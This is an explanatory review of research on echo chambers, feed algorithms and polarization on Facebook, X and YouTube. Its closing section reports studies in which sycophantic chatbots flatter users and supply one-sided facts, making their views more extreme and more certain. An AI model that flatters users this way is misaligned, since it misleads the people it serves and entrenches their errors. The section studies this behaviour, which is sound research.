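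In the Facebook data on vaccines and the Twitter data on abortion, users formed two clusters, and those in each cluster were surrounded by people who agreed with them. Reddit's politics forum and Gab each had a single cluster, which leaned left on Reddit and right on Gab. Cinelli and colleagues concluded that Facebook and Twitter had clear echo chambers and that Reddit and Gab did not.

However, their definition requires two opposed camps. Without that requirement, Gab as a whole might count as an echo chamber, depending on how much its users hear from people elsewhere. Data from Gab alone can't show that.

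Later reviews found that whether studies detect echo chambers depends on their method. *A systematic review of echo chamber research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covered 129 studies. Those that measured homophily in networks or used computational methods often found echo chambers, while those that measured what people were exposed to tended not to. *Echo Chambers on Social Media*, an earlier review of 55 studies, also found that method seemed to influence the results heavily.

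Part of the reason is that the methods cover different people. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 users post political links. Like-minded people supply 90 percent of what those 50 see and 50 percent of what everyone else sees. A researcher who infers opinions from links can study only the 50 and will find echo chambers, while one who records what all 1,000 see will find that like-minded people supply an average of 52 percent of it.

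*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) has the most complete data on what people see in their feeds. The study, done with Meta, covered all adult Americans who used Facebook in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4 percent of their feed from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7 percent from opposing ones. About a fifth of users got more than 75 percent from like-minded sources, and slightly more than a fifth got less than 25 percent. Politics made up about 7 percent of the median user's feed.

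Algorithms can make people's feeds more one-sided than their own choices would. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* found that, for 51 far-left users, the algorithm amplified posts from far-left friends by about 22 percent and reduced posts from right-leaning friends by about 11 percent. Together, these changes would multiply the ratio of far-left to right-leaning posts by about 1.4. Both estimates are very uncertain, though, and the true reduction could easily be zero.

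Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) used 100,000 automated accounts to follow trails of YouTube recommendations (*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*). The system recommended videos that matched an account's politics, but the recommendations didn't become meaningfully more extreme in ideology along the trail. However, a growing share came from conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic channels, especially for right-leaning accounts.

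None of this evidence shows that anyone's opinion changed. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommender systems, found more evidence of skewed exposure than of changed attitudes.

### Showing people the other side

In an experiment published in 2018, Christopher Bail and colleagues paid regular Twitter users in the United States to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organizations and other opinion leaders on the opposing side. Republicans became substantially more conservative. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but that change was not statistically significant.

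*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* reports a two-month Facebook experiment in which people who saw news from the other side became less hostile to the opposing party. This may not conflict with the previous finding, because it concerns affective polarization rather than opinions. The sources also differed, and people may resist a news outlet less than a rival politician.

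The Republicans' reaction is a problem for the Partisan Confidence model, in which opponents can't push anyone's opinion further away. It is also some of the better evidence for repulsion, which experiments on discussion have mostly not found. The experiment can't show whether the Republicans reacted against the arguments or the people making them.

### Reducing like-minded content on Facebook

Nyhan and colleagues did the opposite. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, around the American presidential election, they moved posts from like-minded sources lower in the feeds of about half of 23,377 volunteers. The others kept their ordinary feeds. The table shows the average share of each kind of source and two ratios calculated from those shares.

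| | Ordinary feed | Reduced feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Opposing sources | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Ratio of like-minded to all other content | 1.16 | 0.57 |
| Ratio of like-minded to opposing content | 2.59 | 1.30 |

On a typical day, a person with the reduced feed saw about 51 fewer posts from like-minded sources but only about 16 more from opposing ones. Most people follow few opposing sources, so there were few opposing posts to replace the ones removed.

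The researchers then measured eight political attitudes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. They found no measurable effect on any of them and could rule out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more. A change of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. They also found no effect in any subgroup, including people who had seen the most like-minded content beforehand.

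People partly undid the treatment. They were more likely to react to, comment on or share the like-minded posts they still saw, and less likely to do the same with opposing posts.

For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues tested only a reduction in like-minded content. They point out that increasing it might do more harm than reducing it does good.

Another team in the same project ran a related experiment over the same three months. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change.

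Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that the ordinary feed was unusual at the time. Meta made 63 emergency changes to its algorithm around the election, and the exact dates and effects of many of them are still not public. In a separate dataset, the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 percent over an overlapping period.

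The emergency changes may have made the difference between the two feeds larger than usual. Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24 percent fall and were in force throughout the experiment, the share would usually be only about 22 percent lower. Guess and colleagues acknowledged that another ranking system might give different results, but they didn't report that the system changed during their experiment.

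The objection is much weaker against the study by Nyhan and colleagues, because both of its groups used the algorithmic feed. The emergency changes therefore can't explain why the groups had similar attitudes afterward, though they may have made both feeds tamer than usual, so the treatment had less to remove.

### Slanted recommendations on YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube whose recommendations they could control. In three of their four experiments, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each from a set of four recommendations. Liberals and conservatives always began with a video they were likely to agree with. A slanted system recommended three videos on the same side as the one just watched and one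 on the opposite side, while a balanced system recommended two of each.

Compared with the balanced system, the slanted system lowered the liberal share of the videos conservatives chose by 12 percentage points, about the drop that random clicking would produce. It raised that share by 6 points among liberals.

The slanted system hardly changed its users' opinions. In one experiment on the minimum wage, conservatives who used it ended 0.03 points further right on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who began with a conservative video ended 0.05 points further right. The effects on affective polarization were too small to distinguish from zero, as were almost all the other effects on opinions.

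The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", in which each video is more extreme than the last. Participants watched a fixed sequence, so they couldn't avoid the extreme videos. Sequences that became more extreme had no more effect than sequences that stayed the same. Moderates did move slightly toward the side of the videos they watched, so the method could detect persuasion.

The four experiments had 8,883 participants, but the average session lasted only 23 minutes. Liu and colleagues can't rule out effects that take months, or effects on a small and unusually susceptible group. They also studied viewers individually, without friends to talk to, so the experiments test the effect of a one-sided selection of videos, not the effect of a like-minded group.

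### Hostile posts on X

The Facebook and YouTube experiments changed which side people heard from. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), later published in Science, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues instead changed how much hostility people saw.

In an experiment in the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans used a browser extension that reordered their feeds on X. A language model scored each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

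One experiment moved hostile posts far down the feed, and another added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's own politics. In both, participants used an unchanged feed for three days before the week-long treatment began. Each experiment had its own control group.

| | Hostile posts reduced | Hostile posts increased |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
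| Warmth toward the other party, day after treatment | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Anger while using the feed | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |

The scales for warmth and anger both run from 0 to 100. The changes in warmth are statistically significant but imprecise, and the true effects could be close to zero or about twice the estimates. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that these changes equal roughly three years of the long-run rise in partisan hostility. That comparison makes a two-degree shift sound larger than it is, and nobody measured whether the shift lasted.

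Adding about 11 hostile posts a day had an effect roughly as large as moving 85 lower in the feed. That fits Nyhan and colleagues' suspicion that increasing harmful content matters more than reducing it, but the estimates are too rough to settle the question.

The result also helps explain why reducing like-minded content on Facebook had so little effect. That treatment lowered the share of uncivil posts only from 3.15 to 2.81 percent. If hostile posts are what make people dislike the other party, filtering posts by who wrote them will leave most of the hostile ones in the feed.

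X's own algorithm may favour such posts. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, people who read posts picked by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm felt better about their own side and worse about the other than people who read posts from a chronological feed. They rated their feelings straight after reading each post, so the effect may have been brief.

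### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the algorithm as a whole. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one. About three quarters were already using the algorithmic feed, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and off.

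The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers for opinions mean a move to the right.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

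Switching the algorithm on had a significant effect on everything except the last row. Switching it off had no significant effect on anything.

The likely reason is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. It promoted political activists and conservative posts and showed fewer posts from news organizations. People who switched to it began following more conservative activists, and afterwards even their chronological feeds would have contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts. Those who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, so part of its influence remained.

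An experiment that only removes an algorithm can therefore miss effects the algorithm has already had. This may apply to the Facebook results too. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, which could also explain why only those people changed their opinions.

The average user moved to the right, rather than each side moving further in its own direction, so this isn't straightforward evidence of group polarization. The shift seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. A move to the right would make Republicans more extreme in the direction they already leaned, but the sample was too small to establish that the parties responded differently.

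### Do the null results count against threshold models?

If every post had the same influence, the ratio of like-minded to other content on Facebook would roughly estimate the bubble number. This ratio fell from 1.16 to 0.57 in the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues. Both figures are far below 5.83, the Partisan Confidence model's threshold when people don't discount outsiders. Fewer than one in five users may have had a feed with a ratio that high. On these assumptions, the model doesn't guarantee that opinions would have drifted to extremes without the treatment.

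The comparison changes if people discount opponents. If sources that are neither like-minded nor opposing exert no pull, as neutral speakers do in the model, the treatment lowers the ratio of like-minded to opposing content from 2.59 to 1.30. If users also give opponents only a fifth of their full weight, the ratio falls from 13 to 6.5. Both values are above the threshold, but the group's resting level against completely hostile outsiders still falls from +0.83 to +0.58. That would be a large change, so a threshold alone doesn't explain the null result.

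Two features of the experiment might explain the result. First, Nyhan and colleagues treated individuals, not groups. Only about one in 20,000 American Facebook users had the reduced feed, so nearly all of a participant's friends kept their usual feeds and, presumably, their usual opinions. Second, Facebook is only one of many influences. The table shows where a treated person who starts at +0.83 would eventually settle in the model.

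| Who has the reduced feed | Share of all influence that comes from Facebook | Eventual opinion |
|---|---|---|
| The whole group | 100% | +0.58 |
| One member | 100% | +0.69 |
| One member | 10% | +0.82 |

In the last row, the other 90 percent of influence keeps its original mix, so the predicted change is so small that even a very large experiment could miss it. This also makes the model hard to refute, because almost any null result fits the model if Facebook's share of influence is assumed to be low enough.

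Exposure shares differ from influence weights in other ways. Most of the posts weren't about politics, and holiday photos probably don't affect anyone's views on taxes. Nyhan and colleagues classified sources by the politics of their audiences, so a like-minded source could still post an opposing argument. A close friend's post may also influence a user more than a stranger's. Some like-minded sources are pages run by strangers, who aren't part of the user's bubble.

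Averages can also hide a threshold effect. Suppose 5 percent of participants are in groups close enough to the threshold for the treatment to matter, and each becomes half a standard deviation less extreme. If nobody else changes, the average effect is 0.025 standard deviations, about the size of the estimates Nyhan and colleagues couldn't distinguish from zero. Their subgroup tests would detect this only if those people differed from other participants on something the researchers measured.

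Time is another difficulty, since three months might correspond to a hundred of the model's steps or only two. By the autumn of 2020, American voters had also had years to form opinions about Donald Trump, and a group that has already drifted to an extreme has little room left to move. The X experiment fits this explanation, since it changed opinions about current events but not party identity.

Experiments that change individual users' feeds also miss how a platform affects what people write. If an algorithm rewards hostile posts, users may learn to write more of them, which makes everyone's feed more hostile, including those in the control group. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this criticism of the chronological-feed experiment. A better test of the models would change the feeds of whole communities, preferably on an issue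 where opinions are still forming, and compare several levels of isolation instead of two.

### Agreeable chatbots

A chatbot that always takes the user's side resembles a small echo chamber. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Steve Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and several language models. Brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Chatbots that challenged people's views had the opposite effect, but people liked them less and were less willing to use them again.

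The agreeable chatbots both praised the user's opinion and supplied facts that supported it. Rathje and colleagues found that the one-sided facts made people more extreme and more certain, while the praise mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This result favours persuasive arguments theory over accounts based on approval, such as Banisch and Olbrich's model.

Participants also tended to see the agreeable chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as biased, although both were following instructions. In the model's terms, they discounted the chatbot that challenged them and gave full weight to the one that agreed.

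Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in personal disputes. People who discussed a real conflict with an agreeable chatbot became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

The Partisan Confidence model predicts that users drift steadily in such conversations. Suppose a chatbot always repeats the user's opinion with the same confidence and has an influence weight of 0.3. A user who starts at +0.3 reaches +0.65 after five conversations, whereas under averaging the user never moves. The experiments favour the Partisan Confidence prediction, but only for brief conversations, and their chatbots added facts instead of just repeating the user.

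A chatbot differs from a group of friends in ways that could make the drift stronger or weaker. Friends eventually run out of new arguments, and one of them may disagree. A chatbot can keep producing arguments for almost any position, and an agreeable one never dissents. But users have no group members to impress or outdo, so social comparison should play little part. A chatbot is also easier to ignore than a friend, because users don't have to live with its disapproval.

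A chatbot's agreement isn't evidence for a view if it would have supported the opposite view too, though the facts it mentions may still be true and useful. A user who notices this should also ask for the case against their view.

The same system can also push opposed users apart. An agreeable chatbot can tell both a supporter and an opponent of gun control that they are right, in separate conversations that don't affect each other. Friends with different views at least influence one another when they meet.

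Chatbots can also challenge what users believe. In an experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024), 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with a chatbot that argued against it with specific evidence. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the drop persisted two months later. Many of them had presumably heard and dismissed general objections before, but the chatbot could respond to each person's own reasons.
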